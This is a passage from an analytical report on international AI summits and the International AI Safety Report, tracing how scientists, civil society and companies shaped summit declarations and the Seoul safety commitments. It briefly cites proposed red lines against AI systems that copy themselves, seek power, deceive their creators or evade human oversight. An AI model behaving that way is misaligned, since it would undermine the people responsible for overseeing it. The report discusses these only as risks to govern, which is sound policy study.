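Eight experts, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, commented on the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. On the second day of the summit, the government commissioned Bengio to chair an international review of research on frontier AI, and the countries present agreed to support it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The review had a "narrowly defined scope". It would summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations and be published before the next summit.

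The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes how the report is written. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, with advice from a secretariat that the British government provides. Governments each nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and should meet at least twice. The chair and the secretariat look for agreement among the panel's members. If they cannot find it, the chair decides, and members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The chair also has the final say on the report's scope and wording.

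If a government's nominee thinks a draft exaggerates how much a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, the nominee can argue the point at a panel meeting and present studies with contrary findings. If the writers want to keep the passage and Bengio agrees, it stays. The nominee can ask for a footnote, but the government cannot delete the passage.

The UK government said that these rules drew on good practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A major difference is that governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes the result hard for governments to disown. Bengio's writers have more freedom, but governments have less reason to feel bound by what they write.

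The panel has fewer academics than its name suggests. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists 30 country nominees, only five of them with a university affiliation. About half worked for a ministry or another government body, and Japan's nominee came from Sony. Academics therefore influence the report mostly as writers and senior advisers, whom the chair chooses.

### Three editions before three summits

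The interim edition came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, where ministers drew on it in their session. Few outsiders have had their work on the ministers' agenda at any summit.

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, with 96 contributors, appeared on 29 January 2025. Ministers could use it to prepare for their conversations in Paris, but it came late for the summit statement, which EU governments finished voting on eight days later. The French and British ministers responsible for AI welcomed the report in a joint foreword, writing that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety", but the foreword committed neither government to anything.

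It is also hard to keep an annual report on AI current. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI released results showing that its new model, o3, did far better than any earlier model on several difficult tests. Bengio added a note reminding readers that AI had advanced since the team finished writing. The team later began publishing shorter updates between editions, such as Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025), which covered technical safeguards and risk management.

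The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. By this edition, early drafts went to specialists in each subject, and a combined draft went to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that pace, delegates to the Geneva summit, sixteen months after Delhi, will need more recent findings.

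The United States is not among the countries that nominated panel members for the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. It had a nominee in January 2025, and the UK government's panel list for July 2025 includes a new one, a lawyer at the Commerce Department. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final report. The report did not need their approval, but the US absence matters because many of the leading AI developers are American.

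India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword supporting the second edition, as did his British counterpart. Vaishnaw wrote that, for India and the Global South, safety was closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data was essential. These points reflected the Indian government's priorities for its summit more than the report's main subjects.

The report has continued through three changes of summit host, but it still depends heavily on Britain. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find a permanent international home for it. If a future British government withdrew before then, someone else would have to provide the staff.

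### Demands that nobody commissioned

On 24 October 2023, eight days before the Bletchley summit, 24 researchers published a short paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio et al., 2023). They included three Turing Award winners (Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao) and the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman. They warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems.

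They wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted regulators to register powerful models, protect whistleblowers, monitor supercomputer use and test models for dangerous capabilities before release. They said developers should be liable for reasonably foreseeable and preventable harms, and governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to pause it.

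No government seems to have answered the paper point by point. At Bletchley, governments and companies agreed that models should be tested before release, one of the paper's demands, but made the arrangement voluntary. There is no sign that anyone adopted the budget rule. The rule sets a clear number but would be hard to enforce, since a company could get much closer to a third by relabeling ordinary product testing as safety research.

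A new version of the paper appeared in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. The University of Oxford (2024) announced it with a warning from 25 leading AI scientists that governments had made too little progress since Bletchley. Philip Torr, an Oxford engineer and co-author, said it was time to move on from "vague proposals". The timing was good for attracting journalists but left very little chance of changing the text that ministers were about to endorse.

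The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more private. They bring Chinese and Western scientists together for a few days to agree on a statement, and usually to present it to officials. The first took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. Its organisers wanted to inform talks between governments, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which lists the signatories of all four statements, and on summaries of the statements.

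| Dialogue | Date | Signatories | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park | October 2023 | 19 | Registration and independent audits of advanced models; immediate shutdown procedures for unsafe ones; more money for safety research |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | 24 | "Red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | 31 | International plans for emergencies; proof from developers that their systems will not cross red lines; research on how to verify such claims |
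| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | 32 | Compulsory safety evaluations and monitoring; global red lines that others can verify; systems that are safe by design |

Only the Ditchley Park meeting was held close to a summit. The Beijing meeting came ten weeks before Seoul, and the last two came five and seven months before the next summit. An earlier date gives officials time to use a statement, but one issued in September attracts less attention at a February summit.

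The dialogues' main asset is access to China. After signing the Beijing statement, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. This is the organisers' own account of a private meeting, and the Chinese government does not seem to have made any public commitment afterwards. Even so, the contact was unusual. Two months later China endorsed neither main text from Seoul, although Chinese and Western scientists had just agreed on much more specific limits.

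Some signatories were not independent academics. Fu Ying, who signed in Beijing, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, according to *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter. A senior official from Singapore's digital regulator signed in Venice, and staff of AI companies signed in both cities. Such signatories can take a proposal back to an institution with the power to act on it, but they may also keep out of the text whatever that institution would find hardest to accept. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happened.

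### Conferences in Paris and Delhi

The French government made science part of the official programme for its summit. On 6 and 7 February 2025, the Institut Polytechnique de Paris held two science days with 94 speakers and more than 3,800 participants, according to the institute's *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025). Anne Bouverot opened the conference, and three French ministers attended.

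The conference's chairs, Jordan and Moulines, introduced the programme, which covered mathematics, biology, health, economics and the environment. One session presented Bengio's report, and another discussed how to set up a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations. Unions, which many policy events had not included, were represented in a session on algorithmic management, where an official of the International Trade Union Confederation joined a panel with the staffing company Adecco.

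The speakers disagreed about what governments should do. Michael Jordan, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Inria, argued that regulators should focus more on the outcomes of interactions between people and AI systems and less on the underlying algorithms. Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, wanted to "go beyond mere AI safety" and ask how AI could strengthen democracy. Institut Polytechnique de Paris reports that a majority of scientists favoured open and transparent AI, but does not say how this was measured.

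The participants do not seem to have adopted a joint statement, which is normal for an academic conference. Ministers therefore heard a wide range of views but no demand they had to accept or refuse. A demand would have come too late for the Paris statement anyway.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a society of researchers, held its first conference in Paris on the same two days. It held its second there in late February 2026, just after the Delhi summit closed. Child safety is one of the association's four policy priorities, according to Ganesh, who hoped the next summit would take it up.

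The official programme in Delhi included a one-day research symposium, which Ganesh described as high-level. As in Paris, the symposium does not appear to have produced a joint demand.

### Following one demand to Seoul

The demand that came closest to success was for limits at which developers must act. In the October 2023 paper, Bengio and colleagues asked companies to make "if-then commitments", promises to take specific safety measures if their systems showed specific dangerous capabilities. A company might promise that if tests show a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it will not release the model until its safeguards withstand attempts to get round them. The researchers meant these promises to fill the gap until governments passed laws.

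In Beijing the following March, scientists called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes enforcing these limits through national regulation and international cooperation.

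On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company promised to publish a framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that threshold. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below it.

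| | October 2023 paper | Beijing statement | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | Specific dangerous capabilities | Any of the red lines | Risks above a threshold |
| What happens then | Safety measures chosen in advance; governments ready to pause development of the most capable systems | Nobody may develop the system | The company does not develop or deploy the model unless it can reduce the risk |
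| Who sets the limit | Companies at first, then regulators | Scientists propose it and governments adopt it | Each company, with advice from governments and others |
| Who checks | Independent reviewers | National regulators, with international cooperation | No designated body; the companies promise transparency |

The companies accepted the basic structure, including the possibility of stopping, which is a major public concession for competing businesses. But they kept the power to set the limits themselves. A company can set its threshold high, and can revise its framework if a new model comes close to that threshold. The independent scrutiny that the scientists demanded would have made this harder.

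The scientists seem to have had some influence. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement, and ten weeks later Zhipu was one of the 16 companies. It had not been among the seven developers that published safety policies for Bletchley. The British government's announcement in Seoul also quoted supportive comments from professors Bengio, Gillian Hadfield, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng. All four had signed the Beijing statement, so officials evidently knew these scientists and valued their approval.

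Officials could also have based the Seoul commitments on companies' existing safety policies and asked other firms to adopt similar ones, which would explain the commitments well without the scientists' texts. Anthropic had published a policy with capability thresholds in September 2023, a month before the scientists' paper. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) shows that the British government encouraged leading developers to publish safety policies before Bletchley. All seven that did so later signed in Seoul, where OpenAI pointed out that it had adopted its own framework the previous year.

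Zhipu's signature is also weaker evidence than it first appears. The head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also signed the Beijing statement, but ByteDance was not among the original 16 companies that signed in Seoul. Most of those 16 had nobody at the Beijing meeting.

The *Science* version came out only a day before the companies' announcement, too late to have caused it. In the earlier texts, scientists publicly asked for something like the Seoul commitments before most companies agreed to them. That timing doesn't establish whether the scientists persuaded anyone or whether researchers, officials and company safety teams were developing the same idea together. The second explanation seems more likely to me because the field is so small, but settling the question would require early drafts of the commitments or testimony from the officials who negotiated them.

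Governments were slower to set limits of their own. According to the UK government, ministers in Seoul agreed to develop shared risk thresholds with companies, civil society and academics, and to discuss proposals before the Paris summit. Four days before the leaders met in Paris, speakers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the British AI Safety Institute and a nuclear safety agency, among others, were still debating "Why (or why not) thresholds?" at a round table during the science days.

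The company frameworks have lasted better. In the 2026 edition of the safety report, Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published or updated a framework during 2025. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and New York has a similar law, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* Bengio had said in Seoul that regulation would have to accompany the voluntary promises. The two state laws provide some of that regulation, although they did not come from a summit.

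### Whose science reached the summits

One objection to all this work is that it came from a narrow group, mostly computer scientists interested in extreme risks. The October 2023 paper had a historian, a psychologist and a few specialists in law and policy among its authors, but the large majority were computer scientists. The British government had likewise promised Bengio the support of "leading AI academics", which suggests technical researchers more than sociologists or labour economists.

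The two routes also share many people. Seven of the paper's 24 authors later worked on the January 2025 report: Bengio as chair, Sören Mindermann as scientific lead, and Hinton, Yao, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang as senior advisers. When the report and the scientists' statements agree, a minister should not treat them as two independent opinions. Bengio's position is particularly delicate because he chairs a report that must stay neutral on policy while signing statements that demand specific policies.

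The January 2025 report itself is the best reply. Its writers included Chinasa Okolo, who had signed the critical attendees' statement at Bletchley, and Deborah Raji, who had spoken at the rival People's Summit. Its senior advisers included the economist Daron Acemoglu and two more signatories of the Bletchley statement, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake. Six of the report's 13 sections on particular risks dealt with effects on society as a whole, such as job losses, environmental damage and the concentration of AI research in a few countries, and another covered bias.

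This reply is weaker for the second edition, which has only eight such sections. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, which left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright but kept jobs and human autonomy. Okolo and Raji are no longer listed as writers, though Acemoglu, Nelson and Schaake remain as advisers.

There was a reasonable case for the change. The scientific report for the summits was originally commissioned as a narrow one, and evidence about frontier risks is scarce enough to need careful treatment. The report was also meant to complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which could cover broader concerns. But according to Brookings, that panel's first report informed a UN meeting in Geneva in the summer of 2026, months after the Delhi summit. Energy efficiency was one of Delhi's seven themes, but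 the summits' report no longer had a section on AI's environmental impact.

The panel also covers a wider range of countries than the writing team. Governments including those of Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Indonesia nominated panel members, who comment on drafts. The 2026 edition lists 33 writers working under Bengio. Only one, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing, is listed with an organisation clearly based outside Europe and North America.

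Outside reviewers add some variety. The 2026 edition lists 30 of them under civil society, up from 19 a year earlier, including the African Centre for Technology Studies and India's Digital Futures Lab. That category also includes Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association. It includes no trade union, although the report has a section on the labour market.

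## Whether participation changed declarations and commitments

Several things that outside groups campaigned for appear in the summit texts. The Paris statement mentions social dialogue, market concentration and public-interest AI, and the Delhi declaration uses "multistakeholder" twice. The campaigns may not be the reason, because governments and international organisations were already using much of the same language, and hosts had their own reasons to include it.

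### A test for influence

A group's claim to have influenced a summit text is convincing if it meets four conditions:

1. The group made its demand before governments settled the text.
2. The demand appears in the text in a recognisable form.
3. The host's earlier drafts and plans did not include it.
4. No other source is more likely.

On 10 February 2025 European trade unions asked Emmanuel Macron to act against AI monopolies. The summit statement released the next day includes the aim of "avoiding market concentration", but the unions' request cannot have prompted that phrase, because it was already in a draft dated 30 January, which Transformer's *Leaked* published in full.

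Wording has to be recognisable to be traced to a particular group, because summit texts are full of terms that almost everyone supports. The privacy software non-profit OpenMined says that its submission inspired four of the deliverables recommended after the French consultation, including global standards for auditing AI. The Paris statement includes the word "audit" in a list of eight things that a new initiative will support, but anyone could have suggested that word.

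The host's plans matter because a government that already intended to include something would have done so without the campaign. Other sources matter for a similar reason. If a charity and the OECD both recommend the same principle, a negotiator is more likely to have copied it from the OECD, because the negotiator's government has probably endorsed the OECD's texts.

Suppose a consumer group asks in October for a public register of the AI systems that welfare offices use. The host's published plans and its December draft have no register, but the January draft has one and uses two of the group's own criteria for what it should cover. No UN or OECD text has anything similar. This case would meet all four conditions, and it would be good evidence that the group influenced the text even if no official confirmed it. None of the best-known claims about the four summit declarations has evidence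 nearly this strong.

The test is strict, so a claim that fails it may still be true. If someone persuades a French envoy in July and the idea is already in the first draft, the drafts won't show that person's influence. The test also misses cases where a group persuades a government to keep a phrase that others want to delete.

Public drafts are also scarce. The versions of the Paris statement that EU officials discussed on 14 and 21 January 2025 are not public, and the oldest public version of the Delhi text is from six days before that summit. There seem to be no public drafts from Bletchley or Seoul.

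The sentence about the Paris governance group's map is in the 7 February version that the Council of the EU circulated, but not in the 30 January draft or the adopted text. The January draft already has the wording about other international forums that governments adopted. Negotiators may have added the sentence about the map in early February and then returned to the older wording, or two versions may have been circulating at once.

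### The four declarations compared

The table below compares official texts published by the UK government, the Australian government, the Prime Minister of Canada and the Embassy of India in Belgrade. The embassy's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) is the source for Delhi. The Seoul column combines the leaders' declaration with the ministers' longer statement.

| Matter | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | Delhi, 2026 |
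|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Their protection "needs to be addressed" | Cooperation to protect them; a reference to human rights law | AI should be "human rights based" | No mention |
| Labour | Employment is one area where AI is already in use | Retraining; easing the burden on employees while protecting their rights | Observatories on AI and jobs; working conditions; social dialogue | Skills and retraining |
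| Environment | AI can help with climate and biodiversity | Developers should consider their own footprint | AI should be sustainable; an observatory on its energy use | AI systems should be energy efficient |
| Market concentration | No mention | No mention, but better access to AI resources for small firms and universities | "Avoiding market concentration" | No mention, but more affordable access to AI resources |
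| Civil society's role | To work with states, companies and academia | To collaborate on governance and on risk thresholds | Listed among the summit's participants; "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" | Not named; "multistakeholder engagement" |
| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" is possible | Severe risks from weapons and from models that evade human oversight | No mention, but praise for the earlier summits' work on safety | No mention, but a section on secure AI |
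| Follow-up | A meeting in 2024; support for a research network | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | A UN dialogue and scientific panel; a list of coming events | Continued cooperation, with no date |

Campaigners have most reason to be encouraged by progress on the environment. At Bletchley, governments treated AI only as a help to the environment. At Seoul, they asked developers to consider their own energy and resource use, and in Paris they announced an observatory with the International Energy Agency. Better wording is still a modest gain, and the digital rights group Access Now, which attended the Paris summit, said it was concerned by the lack of action on sustainability.

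The first three texts all mention human rights and civil society, while the Delhi text mentions neither. India admitted far more people than any earlier host, so wider access did not bring more influence. But four texts from four hosts are too few to show that openness weakened the wording. A more likely reason is that India wanted as many governments as possible to endorse the text.

Jessica Galissaire, an expert interviewed by Euronews (2025) after the Paris summit, said that when so many countries draft a text together, the "smallest common denominator" often makes it very weak. The problem was worse in Delhi, where the endorsers included the United States, China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar. Any of them might have refused to endorse a text containing a phrase it strongly disliked.

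### What the French consultation got

*Did the Paris AI Action Summit Deliver on the Priorities of Citizens and Experts?*, an assessment by The Future Society, compared the summit's results with the priorities of the French consultation. The gaps it identified included corporate accountability, which 77% of citizens had supported, and risk thresholds for pausing AI development, which had 68% support. Both figures come from people who chose to take part in an online vote, but they are well above the level the organisers set for counting a proposal as popular.

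The organisation was more positive about other parts of the text. Its executive director, Nick Moës, told Transformer before the summit that the energy observatory was an "important step forward" and in line with recommendations from the consultation. He called the planned platform for public-interest AI "promising", but wanted governments to do more about systemic risks and harms to particular groups.

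The Future Society had led the expert half of the consultation, so it was not a neutral judge. Its *Citizens and Experts Unite* had described the exercise as a landmark that set "a new standard for inclusive policy development". It therefore had a reason to find that the consultation had influenced the summit. It also had a reason to find gaps, since an organisation that works on AI governance needs there to be problems left to solve. Its assessment is more credible because it reported clear failures to meet popular demands.

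Anyone can do a similar check by comparing the consultation's ten proposed deliverables with the statement. Four have a recognisable counterpart:

- The proposed scientific panel on AI risks matches the UN panel that governments promised to set up.
- The task force on disruption to the labour market resembles the network of observatories on jobs.
- The "GreenAI Leaderboard" has a looser equivalent in the energy observatory.
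- The "AI Commons Initiative" is close to the public-interest platform.

The statement omits the other six or supports them only in general terms. These include all three that would have put direct pressure on companies: a report card on their commitments, clear thresholds for oversight, and mandatory efficiency standards. Governments only "note the voluntary commitments" that companies made at earlier summits.

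Even the four matches show only that the summit delivered something people had asked for, not that it did so because they had asked. The clearest example is the scientific panel, which would have been in the statement even if nobody had voted. Governments attribute it there to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, less than a week after the French vote opened and more than two months before the experts' recommendations came out.

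### Social dialogue in the Paris statement

Unions probably influenced the Paris statement's wording on labour. Governments wrote that the observatories would help them use AI to foster "quality and working conditions and social dialogue". Neither working conditions nor social dialogue had appeared in the texts from Bletchley or Seoul. Unions had been demanding a say over AI at work since at least 2023, and France had given them seats in the working group on the subject.

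Pressure also came from France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an official advisory assembly that includes unions and employers. On 14 January 2025 it adopted *Artificial intelligence, work and employment* (Truffat, 2025), a study that called a new social dialogue on AI essential. EU officials discussed a draft of the summit statement the same day, so the study came too late to inspire that draft but could still support anyone who wanted to keep the phrase "social dialogue".

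The claim is weaker on the other conditions. The future of work was one of the summit's five topics from an early stage, so France probably planned to include something about it anyway. "Social dialogue" is also a standard ILO term. UNI Global Union praised the employers' pledge on AI at work for bringing companies into line with frameworks from the ILO, the OECD and the G7, and the language could have come from any of these.

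Unions may still deserve some credit, because they helped shape some of that earlier language, including the joint statement by the G7's union and business groups. If so, they had their influence at other meetings, months or years earlier.

The drafts suggest that unions and rights groups also lost some wording because the negotiation was closed. On 4 February 2025, Hersey (2025) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that the latest drafts had again scaled back ambitions on human rights, job protections and the environment (*Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*).

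The pledge, as published by the French Ministry of Labour, quotes the summit declaration as including a promise "to protect human rights, fundamental freedoms and the environment and to promote social justice". Those words are in neither the 30 January draft nor the final statement. The people who wrote the pledge presumably copied them from an older, stronger draft and didn't notice when negotiators took them out.

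If so, an early version made a clear promise on social justice, which unions would have welcomed, and governments dropped the promise within a few weeks. The final text still refers to "human rights based" AI and human rights law, but presents the protection of human rights as a question for "global reflection". Nobody has said publicly who asked for the change. The unions in the working group had no formal way to object, and may not have known about it.

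Unions are more likely to have influenced the network of observatories than the wording, because the network came from a group in which they took part. There is no published record of whether a union, a ministry or a researcher proposed it.

### Public-interest AI

At the Paris summit, nine governments launched a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator" to support open data, models and audits. The governments were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The platform was the most concrete item in the summit statement, and the initiative behind it was Current AI. Many charities and researchers had wanted a platform like this for years, as an alternative to tools owned by a few large companies.

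It is hard to show that the citizens and experts in the French consultation had much influence on the platform. They recommended a similar AI Commons in December 2024, in time for the January drafts. But the organisers had asked the public how AI could "serve the public good" because public-interest AI was already one of the summit's themes, and an envoy and a working group had been preparing the initiative since the summer.

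The more than 200 people in that working group have a stronger claim to have influenced the outcome. Governments rarely design a foundation by themselves, and the envoy needed people who knew what open datasets cost and which projects already existed. Without them, France would probably still have announced a fund, because it wanted a success to present, but the fund might have had different priorities. Confirming this would require using the group's early papers to compare the envoy's first proposal with what Current AI became.

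The initiative also suited governments that worry about depending on foreign technology. None of the nine founders is home to a company as large as the leading American or Chinese developers, and all could gain from models and data that anyone can use. This is a plausible motive for France in particular, which wanted to catch up with its competitors. Charities can want the same thing as industrial planners for different reasons, but the planners usually have the money to pursue it.

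### "Multistakeholder" in the Delhi declaration

Before the Delhi summit, civil society groups spent almost a year arguing for a process involving governments, companies, researchers and rights groups. In the declaration, governments called for "multistakeholder engagement" and acknowledged a "multistakeholder approach", which on its face looks like a success for the groups.

Earlier summit texts had already used the word "multistakeholder". In Seoul, leaders affirmed the importance of "active multi-stakeholder collaboration". The statement from the Paris summit, which India co-chaired, ties its multistakeholder dialogues to a UN process that began more than twenty years ago. Indian officials who needed a sentence on participation could therefore reuse familiar language.

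The Delhi declaration is also vaguer than its predecessors and gives civil society less recognition. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments listed the groups they meant, and both lists included civil society. In Delhi they did not specify the groups, so a government could meet the commitment by consulting companies and a few universities. In the section on security, the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" but gave civil society no role.

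The summit itself is very unlikely to have affected the declaration's wording, because the text was nearly final before it began. The European Commission told EU governments in mid-January 2026 that it intended to discuss a declaration, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). By 10 February the Council of the EU was circulating a revised version, which differs from the text that governments adopted eleven days later only in small corrections of grammar and spelling. The summit's hundreds of sessions all took place between those two versions. Governments took an extra day to release the declaration but did not change it, so they were probably using the time to collect endorsements.

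Rights groups had asked for far more than the India summit's declaration contains. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), Amnesty International pointed to the continued use of AI in predictive policing, biometric surveillance and the automated administration of welfare, none of which the declaration mentions.

The companies' commitments at Delhi are a partial exception. The Global Network Initiative says it influenced the commitment on AI in more languages. This claim meets more of the conditions than any claim about the declaration, because the organisation had access to the people writing the commitment. But this is the organisation's own account, and the Indian government had wanted AI in more languages from the start, so the organisation more likely improved the details than put the subject on the agenda.

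### Other explanations

In each of these cases something other than participation could explain the text. The likeliest explanation varies from one phrase to the next.

France's industrial aims could explain why the text covers sustainability and market concentration. France wanted investment in AI, and Euronews reported that Macron advertised the country's electricity supply to investors with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". Most of that electricity comes from nuclear power, so a text about sustainable AI also advertised one of France's main advantages. The mention of market concentration comes in a line about making innovation thrive and "driving industrial recovery and development". That wording sounds more like a government trying to help its own companies compete with American ones than a campaigner for breaking up monopolies.

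India had similar interests. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". The declaration has a good deal about affordable access to computing power and spreading successful uses of AI, which India wanted for its own economy. Many development charities wanted these things too and can reasonably be pleased with the result, but they did not need to persuade India.

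Negotiators with a few weeks to agree on a statement tend to reuse language that other governments have already accepted. The Paris statement lists the UN's resolutions and its Global Digital Compact, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the African Union's strategy, and the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and the G20. Most of the statement's principles appear in at least one of these.

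In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed the Paris statement's reference to information integrity, which the Seoul declaration had lacked, but warned that governments had not committed to concrete measures. Press freedom groups may have helped to keep the subject under discussion, but governments raised it too. They had expressed concern about disinformation at Bletchley, and France had its own working group on the manipulation of information.

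Even if this explanation is right, outsiders could still have had some influence, because many of the earlier texts had their own consultations. A rights group that helped shape UNESCO's recommendation in 2021 may have had more effect on the Paris statement than one that lobbied the Élysée in January 2025.

The 30 January draft came ten days after Donald Trump returned to office. Arab News' *Paris AI summit pits innovation ambitions against job loss fears* reported that Trump's removal of AI safeguards had increased pressure on the EU to regulate more lightly. Transformer wrote that the draft's emphasis on "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" might keep the United States from signing. The United States later refused to sign.

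A year later the United States endorsed the Delhi declaration, which contains none of those three words and does not mention "human rights" or "gender". India had seen the United States refuse to sign the Paris statement and had reason to avoid another refusal. The evidence is circumstantial, since no official has confirmed that India left the words out for that reason. But American objections explain the change better than Chinese ones, because China had signed the Paris statement with its references to human rights and gender equality. Russia and Iran, which had not signed in Paris, may also have preferred the shorter text.

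Hersey found that the changes to the Paris drafts gave more prominence to the UN and less to the OECD. The United States is unlikely to have asked for these changes, because it belongs to the OECD and was unhappy with the statement's emphasis on multilateralism. India, China and Brazil, which are outside the OECD, had more to gain from them.

Together, these explanations account for most of the changes from one text to the next. Outside groups did best when a powerful government already wanted something close to what they asked for. They got very little on issues such as surveillance and mandatory standards, where their demands would have burdened a government or a company.

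### Effects that come later

Defenders of participation can reply that the wording of four short declarations is the wrong measure of civil society's influence. Summits last a few days and their texts are not binding, but the meetings bring people together, create new bodies and spread ideas that may appear in national law years later. Climate campaigners, for example, attended many UN conferences before governments adopted the targets they wanted.

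Computer Weekly reported a consensus after the Paris summit that the event had opened more room for competing visions of AI, but with no guarantee that these would win. That is hard to test. More specific predictions are more useful, such as that a body will survive, a later host will adopt an earlier demand or a law will make a promise binding. There is some evidence on each.

The observatories on AI and jobs lasted through their first year. At the labour ministry's conference in February 2026, an ILO official was due to review the network's work, and a director at the French institute Inria was coordinating a network of laboratories that had also begun at the summit. The programme, Arborus' *L'IA & le monde du travail* (2026), also lists speakers from the International Trade Union Confederation, UNI Global Union and all five main French confederations. Unions therefore kept their place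 in the discussion after the summit. The programme does not show what the observatories found or whether any ministry acted on it.

The contacts have also lasted. The coalition for a global citizens' deliberation, which Missions Publiques runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, dates from the Paris summit. A report on a Citizens' Track, republished by the Social Science Research Council, describes the UN's new dialogue on AI and the Geneva summit as chances to give the public more say. So far, these networks have mostly produced plans for more participation.

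Participation has a poor record of changing summit agendas. In April 2025 Renaissance Numérique (2025) published the results of a survey that followed on from the French consultation. The survey repeated the demands for risk thresholds and corporate accountability, and was meant to give civil society a shared list of priorities. None of those priorities is in the declaration from the Delhi summit ten months later. After that summit, the non-profit Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* named meaningful participation by civil society as one of two critical priorities, a demand campaigners had already made before Bletchley.

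A later effect of civil society, on the Seoul commitments, is easier to document. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Governments had no plan to check whether they did, so a civil society group checked. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker, published after the deadline in February 2025, found that six companies had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The group could do this without an invitation because the promises were public and had a date and a list of names. The Paris labour pledge still has no such date or list.

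Publicity alone did not get every company to comply, but California and New York have since passed laws on safety frameworks for large developers. That a legal duty followed a voluntary promise is the best support for the idea that summits have later effects. It is less clear that outsiders caused either step. At least one developer had a framework before the first summit, and state legislators had their own reasons to act. Crediting civil society would require evidence that legislators cited the tracker, or that a clause in one of the laws came from a campaign group's proposal.

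The Geneva summit will further test whether proposals from civil society can succeed after earlier summits have passed them over. The French consultation's idea of a report card on companies' commitments has now gone unanswered at two summits. If the Swiss government adopts it, campaigners could point to a demand from December 2024, a survey that repeated it and a tracker that showed how it could work. That would be much better evidence of influence than anything in the four existing declarations.

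## Broad participation and the focus on catastrophic risk

Outside groups changed few words in the declarations, but their presence may have drawn attention away from catastrophic risk. Some people who want governments to concentrate on that risk fear that every extra delegation and campaign group leaves less time for the most dangerous systems. About 100 people discussed catastrophe at Bletchley, while the Delhi summit was open to the public and its declaration does not contain the word "safety". This difference is consistent with that fear, but wider participation may not explain it, because a great deal else changed in the 27 months between the two meetings.

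### The case for a small summit

When a summit host invites more groups, they raise more subjects. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes an online workshop in May 2026 at which more than 65 people discussed the Geneva summit with Swiss officials. African participants wanted protection for African data and attention to gender equality throughout. Latin Americans wanted companies to check their operations for human rights abuses, and North Americans wanted development banks and other investors involved. Participants also raised surveillance, rare earth mining and the water used by data centres. They presented these subjects as additions to frontier risks, but a two-day summit could not deal with all of them properly.

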